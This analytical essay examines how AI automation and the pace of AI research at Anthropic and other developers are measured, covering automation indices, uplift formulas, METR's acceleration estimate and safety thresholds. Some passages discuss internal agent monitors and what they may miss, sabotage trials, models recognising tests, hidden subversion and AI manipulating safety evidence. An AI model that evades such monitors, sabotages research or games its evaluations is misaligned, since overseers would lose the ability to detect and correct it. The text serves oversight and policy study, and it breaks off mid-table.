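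If each kind of task gets equal weight, the result depends on how finely the list divides the work. Splitting coding into new code and bug fixes, with AI leading two-thirds of each, would raise AI's measured share from 29% to 38% without any change in the team's work. Anthropic's index has 378 kinds of task at its finest level, so it matters a great deal whether each counts equally or in proportion to the work it represents.

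A regulator most wants to know how far AI leads the work that shapes the next model, and no single weighting captures this. In the example, AI leads none of the planning, but an average does not show this. A company could avoid the problem by publishing a separate share for each kind of task that needs an independent check, such as reward calculations, training data and experiment plans.

The mix of tasks also changes over time. If AI makes coding easier, a team that used to take on 60 coding tasks a month may take on 240. If AI still leads two-thirds of them and nothing else changes, the AI-led share of the team's work rises from 46% to 59% by count and from 17% to 33% by hours, even though AI is no more likely to lead any given kind of task. OpenAI's figures on finished tasks have a similar problem.

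Statisticians handle this in price indexes by tracking the same basket of goods each month, and a company could likewise keep its mix of tasks fixed. With a fixed mix, the figures in the example stay at 46% and 17%. But a fixed mix becomes outdated, because it leaves out new work, such as reading agents' logs, and keeps work that nobody does any more. Comparisons between Anthropic's August and February figures need care because a list drawn from July's records may include tasks that hardly existed in February. Publishing a fixed-mix figure alongside one based on the current mix would show how much of a rise comes from changes in the mix.

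### Letting Claude rate Claude

Claude both gathered the evidence for the index and assigned the levels. Using separate models for the two jobs removes some obvious conflicts, but both models may misjudge the same things, and AI graders also make errors. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) ("Anthropic discloses three measures of its internal pace of AI development"), a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum, lists what outsiders would need to trust the result: a method that companies share, and a check of the rating model by a third party or another company's model. An easier test would be to have the staff who did a random sample of the tasks rate them without seeing Claude's answers. Disagreements over whether a task is AL3 or AL4 would be the most important to publish, since the headline result depends on that distinction.

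A sample of tasks drawn from written records could overrepresent the work AI does and underrepresent the planning people do. An agent logs nearly everything it does, while two researchers who settle a question over lunch may leave no record. Careful rating would not correct this bias, because raters never see the unrecorded tasks.

Staff estimates of how much AI helps them may not be accurate. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that staff may overestimate AI's benefits while the tools are new, then underestimate them once they take the tools for granted. Staff may also stop counting a task as part of their job after AI takes it over, so their estimates would leave out that gain.

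### Oversight and computing power

The automation index measures how much work AI leads, but not whether anyone oversees it. Anthropic published two other measures for August and July, covering the oversight of agents and how the company divides its computing power.

In August, about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's busiest internal platform alone. A live monitor checks what agents are about to do and can block or change an action. According to Park, it covered 100% of their actions. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions agents made that month, or more than 20,000 actions. Another system reads transcripts of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week. People see the 50 or so with the highest priority, roughly one in 2,000, so they would not see a serious case that the system ranked too low.

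A low block rate could mean that agents seldom try anything dangerous or that the monitor misses much of what they try. Full coverage doesn't settle which, because a monitor can examine every action and still wrongly let some through. The missing figure is the detection rate, which is the share of deliberately planted bad actions that the monitor stops. Park says outside verification would require this figure and attacks on the system by independent testers.

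Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. The company says this share understates its safety work, because safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. That is plausible, since a researcher can spend weeks designing a test that takes an hour to run. But it also means the 6% can't show whether safety work has enough resources. A count of staff by team would help more with that. The estimate also covers only one week, and a big training run in that week would lower the safety share even if no safety project lost computing power.

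Sources disagree about what a further figure, 12%, measures. Park gives it as safety's share of the computing power used for AI-led research, which would mean that AI-led work leans more towards safety than other research does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as AI-driven work's share of all research computing power. If EconoTimes is right, AI's role would be smaller when measured by computing power than by the 26% figure, though the periods differ and "AI-driven" may not mean the same as AL4.

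### Fourteen metrics and the questions they answer

Chan and colleagues had proposed a much wider set of measures in March. They wanted to track the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap, for example by producing more code than people can review, or narrow it by freeing people to review. Their metrics appear below in the paper's order.

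| Metric | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on tests of research skill | Could AI do the work? | Tests leave out long, messy projects |
| 2. Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Do people still improve the result? | Expensive, and results vary with the people's skill |
| 3. Trials in which an AI has orders to sabotage research | Would the company's monitors catch it? | No evidence on whether AI would do so unprompted |
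| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | How inclined is AI to misbehave? | Models may recognise a test |
| 5. Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | How fast is AI improving? | Many causes besides automation |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Where does AI help, and does safety work gain as much as other work? | Subjective answers |
| 7. Surveys on high-stakes decisions | How far does AI influence choices such as launching a training run? | Staff may play down AI's part |
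| 8. Software logs of researchers' time | Are people moving from doing the work to checking it? | Misses thinking away from the screen, and raises privacy concerns |
| 9. Defects in AI's output, by type of review | Does review catch the mistakes? | People disagree about what counts as a defect |
| 10. Real incidents of attempted subversion | Does AI sabotage work or hide misbehaviour in practice? | Successful concealment goes uncounted |
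| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Does AI replace researchers, and do enough remain to oversee it? | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| 12. Division of computing power by activity | Is more of it going to AI that works inside the company? | Companies sort activities differently |
| 13. Computing power's share of research spending | Is money moving from staff to machines? | Chip prices and large training runs also affect it |
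| 14. List of actions AI may take, with the approval each needs | What may AI do without review? | Practice may differ from the written rules |

Metric 1 is among the easiest to collect because companies already publish scores, but AI systems quickly saturate its tests. One of them, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. METR has the same problem with its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Even a high score would show only that AI could do a task, and a company may have good reasons not to use AI for it.

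Chan and colleagues expect the metrics to work best in combination. More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions, for example, would be more worrying if defects in AI's output were also rising. Metric 9 comes closest to measuring the oversight gap directly, but it is among the hardest to collect because a company has to track which parts of each output came from AI, who reviewed them and when any faults were found. Anthropic's published figures include a version of metric 12, and its counts of blocked actions and flagged transcripts are relevant to metric 10. These figures do not replace metrics 3 and 9, which would show what the monitors and reviewers miss.

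Most of these metrics measure automation that has already happened, so they may give a company little time to react. They can also mislead when research is close to fully automated. By Amdahl's law, the last essential task that people do can limit the pace of research, so the pace could jump when AI takes over that task, even though the metrics barely change. Headcount may also stay high or even rise until shortly before full automation, because each remaining researcher becomes more valuable.

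### Reasons to report high or low

A high figure can help a company sell its models, recruit staff and impress investors. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic published the measures days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. A high figure also makes that call more persuasive, because it is evidence of rapid automation. This does not show that Anthropic inflated the 26%, but the company had little to lose from reporting a large number.

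Companies and researchers also have reasons to report low figures. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, and that researchers might understate AI's part in major decisions to protect their reputations. Those pressures would grow if a law required companies to report the figures or attached new obligations to a particular level of automation. A company could then lower its figure without falsifying anything, by giving more weight to the hours people still spend or adding a routine approval step to its AL5 tasks.

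Companies would have less room for this if they fixed the list of tasks and the weights before they saw the results, and kept publishing the old series whenever they changed the method. Outsiders could also compare the index with figures that are harder to manipulate. Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and research spending already appears in companies' accounts. If a company reported flat automation while its internal agents used a growing share of its chips, it would need to explain the difference. Chan and colleagues rate detailed computing figures as highly sensitive because they reveal strategy to competitors, and suggest that governments collect them in confidence and perhaps publish industry totals.

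Someone still has to check the raw records. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and to have them monitor measures like these. Their access alone will not let the public check the numbers, though. METR studied a related question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

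## Measuring how much faster research goes

AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research, but that share does not measure how much faster the research goes. Published figures for the speedup at Anthropic in 2026 range from 1.1x to 12x. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because the figures measure different things.

### Faster tasks, faster teams and faster progress

Task uplift is the time a task takes a person alone, divided by the time it takes with AI. When Claude found the cause of crashes in Anthropic's training jobs in two hours instead of two or three days, the task uplift was about ten. Labour uplift is how much more a whole team gets done with AI, counting the planning, reading and meetings that AI may not have helped with. The acceleration factor is the pace of AI progress divided by its pace in an earlier period. It is usually lower than the other two, because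 progress also depends on chips, and speeding up researchers does not by itself increase the supply of chips.

Labour uplift needs a more precise definition before anyone can measure it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply to a figure Anthropic published, distinguishes several meanings. A serial uplift of 4x means that AI is as valuable to the company as having staff who do everything four times as fast without AI. A parallel uplift of 4x means that AI is as valuable as having four times as many staff. Parallel uplift is much less valuable because a larger staff needs more coordination and cannot speed up a series of experiments in which each depends on the last.

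Another version of the question is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. People can answer this fairly easily, but the answer may greatly overstate how much AI speeds up their research. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on reading, planning and meetings and 10 hours writing scripts to analyse experiments. In those 10 hours she can write one script by hand or ten with AI. Her week's work with AI would have taken 130 hours without it, instead of 40, so she is 3.25 times as productive on this measure. But if nine of the ten scripts were barely worth having, her research has hardly sped up.

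### Amdahl's law and the shortage of chips

Amdahl's law, S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), converts a task uplift s on a share p of the work into a labour uplift S, provided the team keeps doing the same mix of work. A tenfold gain on half the work gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8x. The same gain on nine tenths of the work gives 1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or 5.3x. Using AI for more of the work matters far more than making it faster at the work it already does, since even a hundredfold gain on half the work gives just under 2x.

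Researchers then have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. A team that produces ideas five times as fast cannot test five times as many on the same chips. Redwood Research uses a simple formula for this:

pace of algorithmic progress = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45

If labour and computing power both double, so does the pace. If labour quadruples and the chips stay the same, the pace rises by only about 2.1x. Algorithms are also just one source of progress, the other being larger training runs. Redwood Research credits algorithms with about two thirds of progress and larger runs with the rest, and assumes that AI's help to researchers does nothing for the growth of the runs:

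acceleration factor = 2/3 × pace of algorithmic progress + 1/3

The table puts the two examples through all three steps, with no extra chips for experiments.

| Tenfold gain on | Labour uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the work | 1.8x | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| Nine tenths of the work | 5.3x | 2.5x | 2.0x |

These results depend heavily on the exponents, which are informed guesses. Redwood Research considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for computing power somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. A labour uplift of 4x would speed up progress by 2.1x with the first pair and 1.3x with the second. The formula also assumes that labour can always partly make up for scarce chips, for example through better-chosen experiments. If it can't, the supply of chips limits how fast progress can go.

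### Asking staff, and timing them

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in the March 2026 poll is hard to place among these quantities. The company also gave a fourfold productivity figure in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the technical account that accompanies a model). Redwood Research complained that almost nothing was public about the survey behind that figure, not even the question or how long people spent on it. If the fourfold figure meant serial labour uplift, AI progress would already have been running about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely and put the labour uplift nearer 1.55x, with low confidence.

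Developers have misjudged AI's effect on their speed before. In a METR trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without, assigned at random. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to the effect of current models, but the misjudgement is more relevant. If Anthropic's staff overestimated in the same proportion, their 4x estimate should be a little under 3x, though they know their tools far better than the developers in the trial did.

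In August 2025, METR began trying to repeat the measurement with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who joined tended to leave out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The missing developers and tasks probably make the measured speedup too low. In its February progress report, METR (2026) took the new data as a sign that newer models do speed developers up, but could not reliably estimate by how much. A company that ran such a trial on its own researchers would probably meet the same refusals.

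Surveys have therefore remained the main source, and their results depend heavily on wording. In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but put the rise in the value of their work at only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. Asked the same question about different dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The comparison over time is probably more useful than any single number, although respondents gave the March 2025 figure from memory a year later.

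Small surveys can also give false reassurance. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (a developer's published argument about how much danger its models pose) used a staff survey as part of its case that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence either way, because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.

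*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that by November 2026 Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x from the company's internal models, three times the March figure. The two figures may not be comparable, because nobody has shown that the two sets of staff were answering the same question.

### How much labour uplift would double the pace

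Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40x, given the observed uplift of 4x. Under Redwood Research's formula, a 5.3x uplift would double progress, and a 40x uplift would speed it up more than fivefold. Redwood Research also estimates that doubling progress would take an uplift of about 8x under the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

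The gap matters to anyone who oversees the company. If Anthropic is right, a labour uplift of 5x leaves years of warning, or at least several model generations, before progress doubles, whereas if Redwood Research is right it leaves none. Most of the disagreement could come from the exponent on labour. Lowering it from 0.55 to 0.3 raises Redwood Research's doubling point from 5.3x to about 21x, and an exponent of 0.25 would raise it to 40x. Anthropic's estimate is therefore not absurd, but it requires chips to matter about three times as much as labour. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or have outsiders review it. It also suggested that staff may have been reporting a general impression, and that Anthropic may have meant only that progress would double once that impression reached 40x.

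Cotra reaches a range of 4x to 9x by a similar route. For overall progress to double through better software alone, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. She treats labour and experimental computing power as equally important, so she squares that number to get the labour uplift. She also considers an effect that Redwood Research's figure leaves out. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each further improvement takes more work than the last. Hiring and new chips made up for this at the old pace but fall short at twice the pace, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10x after several months of acceleration.

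Her figure is close to the 12x that staff report, which she finds striking. The match is weak confirmation, since the self-reports are informal and the range of reasonable answers is wide. But the comparison does count against Anthropic's estimate. If progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, it did so when the reported uplift had risen threefold, well short of tenfold.

### Eight times as much code

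Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate labour uplift without relying on self-reported productivity. He started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI agents. If coding were half the job and the mix of work never changed, as Amdahl's law assumes, the other half would have kept total output, including code, below twice the old level. The eightfold rise therefore means that staff have changed what they do, or that much of the new code has little value.

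Kwa assumed at first that the new code was as good as the old and that people divide their time sensibly between coding and other work. He also assumed that AI helps only with coding, which took up half their time before AI. In the simplest model with these assumptions, research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of other work. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

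That answer barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. The table shows three cases, each consistent with an eightfold rise in code.

| How well code can replace other research work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| Moderately | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| Well | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers turn to their remaining bottlenecks, and only an enormous speedup could explain how they produce so much code in the little time they spend coding. A much smaller speedup is enough if code is a good substitute, because they then spend nearly the whole week coding. The two effects almost cancel out. A company could check which case applies by recording how its researchers spend their time.

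The assumption about quality is much shakier. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing the eightfold rise by the middle estimate, 1.8, and applying the same square-root rule lowers the labour uplift to about 2.1x. People also use AI to write code they would not have written by hand. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, objected that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5x, which would give an uplift of only 1.6x. The eightfold rise also includes product code, so some of the gain may have gone into improving apps rather than models.

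Kwa estimated a speedup of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, not counting any help with planning or writing. He expected the pace of research to double once the speedup reached about 3.5x. His threshold is lower than Redwood Research's 5.3x because he left out the growth of training runs, which dilutes the effect on overall progress. His estimate is more useful than the raw count of code, but a company could improve it greatly by having people judge the length and value of a random sample of old and new code changes.

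### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Unlike all these methods, which start from labour and estimate its effect on progress, METR's November 2026 assessment started from progress itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the process. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup and its forecasts for a future model.

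The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built to put results from many benchmarks on a single scale. A combined index can follow progress for longer than a single test, because harder benchmarks take over when models saturate the easy ones. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration factor = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

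The result was 1.9x, meaning the last year brought roughly two years of progress at the old rate. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x covers only the noise in the scores, and assumes METR's way of analysing them is right. Other reasonable analysis choices gave central estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, so the result is less certain than the interval suggests. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3x or 3x.

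When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, making its progress since then look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case their scores would be a poor guide to its own progress. A regulator would want to know which explanation is right, because the first suggests a modest speedup, while under the second the higher estimate could still hold.

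The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic system card put the factor at about 1.7x, and that it rose to 1.9x with the latest internal models. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. A single jump can easily look like acceleration. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year, but one year it gains 6 extra points by training a much larger model. It gains 21 points that year, an apparent factor of 1.4x, and goes back to 15 the year after.

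The scores fit a mixture of a jump and a lasting acceleration fairly well. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026) replotted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and let the slope change afterwards. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one. This was an informal exercise on very few models, but it suggests that the jump explains only part of the 1.9x.

AECI measures well-specified tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the finding applies to messier work. A model could improve twice as fast at well-specified tasks while its judgment about which research to pursue improved at the old rate. That judgment is the part of the work that AI has taken over least.

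METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. The percentage applies to the extra speed, so if progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9. Without AI, the pace would still be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, and gave AI the larger role in keeping the pace up since. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. Readers can't check much of this reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions.

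The result surprised some well-informed people. Todd had judged in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research analyst behind the formula with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

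### Separating AI's effect from other causes

A new training method could make scores rise faster, just as AI assistance could. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of progress it examined, seemingly because of these models. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, that Anthropic's models show no such acceleration in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

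This explanation fits the timing and would also help explain the lower figure across all developers. But METR, which had evidence it could not publish, still thought AI was the main cause of the current pace, so public evidence cannot settle which explanation is right. The next year of scores should help. If Anthropic is seeing a delayed benefit from reasoning training, its trend line should change slope once and then stay straight, whereas AI assistance should keep making the line steeper as the models improve. OpenAI's scores offer a further test. They already bent upward with reasoning training in 2024, and the company's use of agents grew elevenfold in five months of 2026, so a second bend would be hard to explain without AI assistance.

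The effect of computing power is harder to separate because a company uses it both to train its main models and to run experiments. METR ruled out growth in the computing power used for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in the computing power used for experiments did contribute to the acceleration. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has good reason to double the number of chips for experiments. Under Redwood Research's formula, the pace of research then doubles, with 55% of the gain coming from labour and 45% from chips. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI's labour.

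Tadepalli infers the extra chips from what a sensible company would do. Chips are scarce, and those used for experiments cannot train a large model or serve customers at the same time. If Anthropic could not expand its experiments as fast as its researchers' output grew, AI's share would be higher than 44%.

The right way to divide the credit also depends on the decision being made. If the company bought the extra chips only because AI had given it more to test, a forecaster who wants to know what would have happened without AI should count the chips' contribution as part of AI's effect. A regulator considering a limit on experimental computing power needs to know what would happen if the company had the AI without the extra chips, so the 45% is very useful as a separate number. Tadepalli concludes that the argument favours rules that restrict computing power for research.

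The measured speedup also affects how far we can rely on a shortage of chips to slow AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a speedup of about 2x from more labour rules out chips being a strict bottleneck so far, though they could become one later. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. But if Anthropic was adding experimental chips throughout the past year, that year is a weaker test of what AI can achieve without extra chips.

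Growth in staff and chips can explain an acceleration in research only if it is faster than the old trend. Anthropic was hiring people and buying chips before AI was much use, and that growth helped sustain the old pace. If a company has always doubled its research staff every year and still does, it should not subtract the effect of that hiring when estimating how much AI has sped up its research.

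Anthropic or any other developer could settle much of this with records it already has or could easily start keeping. It would need monthly totals of research staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for training, each compared with its earlier trend. It can measure algorithmic progress separately by training a small model with each quarter's methods on the same amount of computing power. Any improvement then comes from better methods rather than a bigger run, though this test would miss some methods that work only at large scale.

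Those records would not separate AI's help from everything else that improved the methods, but an experiment could. When a new internal model is ready, the company could give it to a randomly chosen half of its research teams immediately and to the rest a month later, keeping each team's chips fixed. Comparing the two groups' results would show how much the new model adds to research when nothing else changes. A month's delay is easier to accept than working without AI, so fewer people should refuse than in METR's trial. The comparison would miss benefits that take longer than a month to appear, and teams with early access would have to avoid sharing the new model's output with the others. The experiment would measure only the gain from one model to the next, so the company would need to repeat it with each new model to estimate the whole effect.

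## Setting a threshold and judging when it is crossed

An estimate that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed has no practical effect until someone decides how fast is too fast. A threshold is a level of capability or pace of progress, set in advance, at which a company or law requires new safeguards. Setting it early helps because the decision is harder once a finished model is ready to use and each week of delay costs money.

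### Capability thresholds and pace thresholds

A capability threshold is based on what a particular model can do, such as the work of a junior researcher. A company can test a model before staff use it in their research, and if the model crosses the threshold, the company knows which model to restrict. The result doesn't depend on how many chips or employees the company has.

It is hard to design a test that still works on a very capable model. In the history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says it adopted two thresholds in March 2025: the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the ability to speed up progress dramatically. By 10 February 2026 it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but it wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The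 blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August. On a saturated test, a model that can barely do the tasks scores about the same as a far more capable one.

A pace threshold is crossed when a company's models improve faster than a set rate. It relates more directly to the harm that worries regulators, because faster progress leaves less time to test each model. It also covers a company whose models could not replace a single researcher but speed up thousands of small tasks. However, nobody can measure the pace until several models exist, and a company that finds its pace has doubled still doesn't know which model to restrict.

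Whoever writes a pace threshold also has to decide whether the cause of a speedup matters. If the worry is that safety testing can't keep up, a doubling of pace is equally bad whether it comes from new staff and chips or from AI. The cause matters a great deal if the worry is that automated research will keep accelerating itself, since a larger staff does not by itself make the next model a better researcher. But a threshold that counts only AI's contribution requires someone to estimate that contribution, which METR found hard even with inside access.

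### Thresholds at three companies

The table compares the thresholds for AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company and level | What a model can do | How fast progress runs | What the company plans or requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five | "Double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, plausibly due in large part to automated research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better internal testing of safeguards, and risk reports with outside review |
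| OpenAI, High | Help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | No threshold | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | No threshold | Substantially faster than historical rates because of AI | Stronger security |
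| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | No threshold | Stronger security still, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

Where Anthropic or OpenAI lists both a capability and a pace at one level, meeting either is enough. The paces the two companies set are far apart. A company whose models improve at 1.9 times the old rate is almost at Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold speedup. OpenAI's most drastic response, a halt, is tied to this very high threshold. That makes some sense, because a halt is expensive and the company would want to be sure. Google DeepMind wrote "substantially" without giving a number, so outsiders can't tell what pace would meet its threshold.

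Anthropic defines a doubling of the rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one. Its example uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If each normally grows threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

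The measures in Anthropic's row are its own plans. Under one, which it calls "eyes on everything", it would keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. It recommends that a developer at the threshold make a strong argument that not even a state-backed team or its own insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations alone, because if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

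### Anthropic's assessments from February to August 2026

Anthropic replaced its whole policy on 24 February 2026, two weeks after describing how hard it was to rule out the entry-level threshold. The version now in force has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says in it that adding an earlier or more easily measured threshold may be sensible. In the February version, the pace threshold was that AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

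Readers pointed out that the new wording could refer to either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement, and said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. The choice still mattered, because research staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain in March, so Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold based on productivity. It chose the better measure, since more productive researchers still have to wait for chips. But Anthropic should have specified the measure before it had results to compare with the threshold.

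METR's outside review of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) came in May, after this clarification. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It relied instead on evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model covered, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Besides criticising the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speedup before full automation, which is the case a pace threshold is meant to cover. It also recommended indicators that would give earlier warning. METR reached the same verdict on the evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account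 of corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

Anthropic's next assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026) published on 14 August, covers models up to 15 July, including one called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Model 2 as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic now called the risk from automated research low. Its early measures, it wrote, suggested that progress had sped up less than twofold. The company attributed the 2025 speedup, with fair confidence, to causes other than AI, but thought that its models now played a key part in keeping up the faster pace.

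Anthropic was less sure in the version of the report it gave METR than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public report could easily have thought the acceleration was well below the threshold.

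METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early warning threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Later, after reading METR's separate assessment of the pace in October, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

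The review of the July models appeared almost four months after the date it covered. If a company were progressing at twice its old pace, it would make more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time.

### The November filings

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that does this in the United States must describe the risks to its business in a registration statement, and investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and the company amended it twice within fifteen days. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the first amendment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares all three versions with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a newly released model.

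| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
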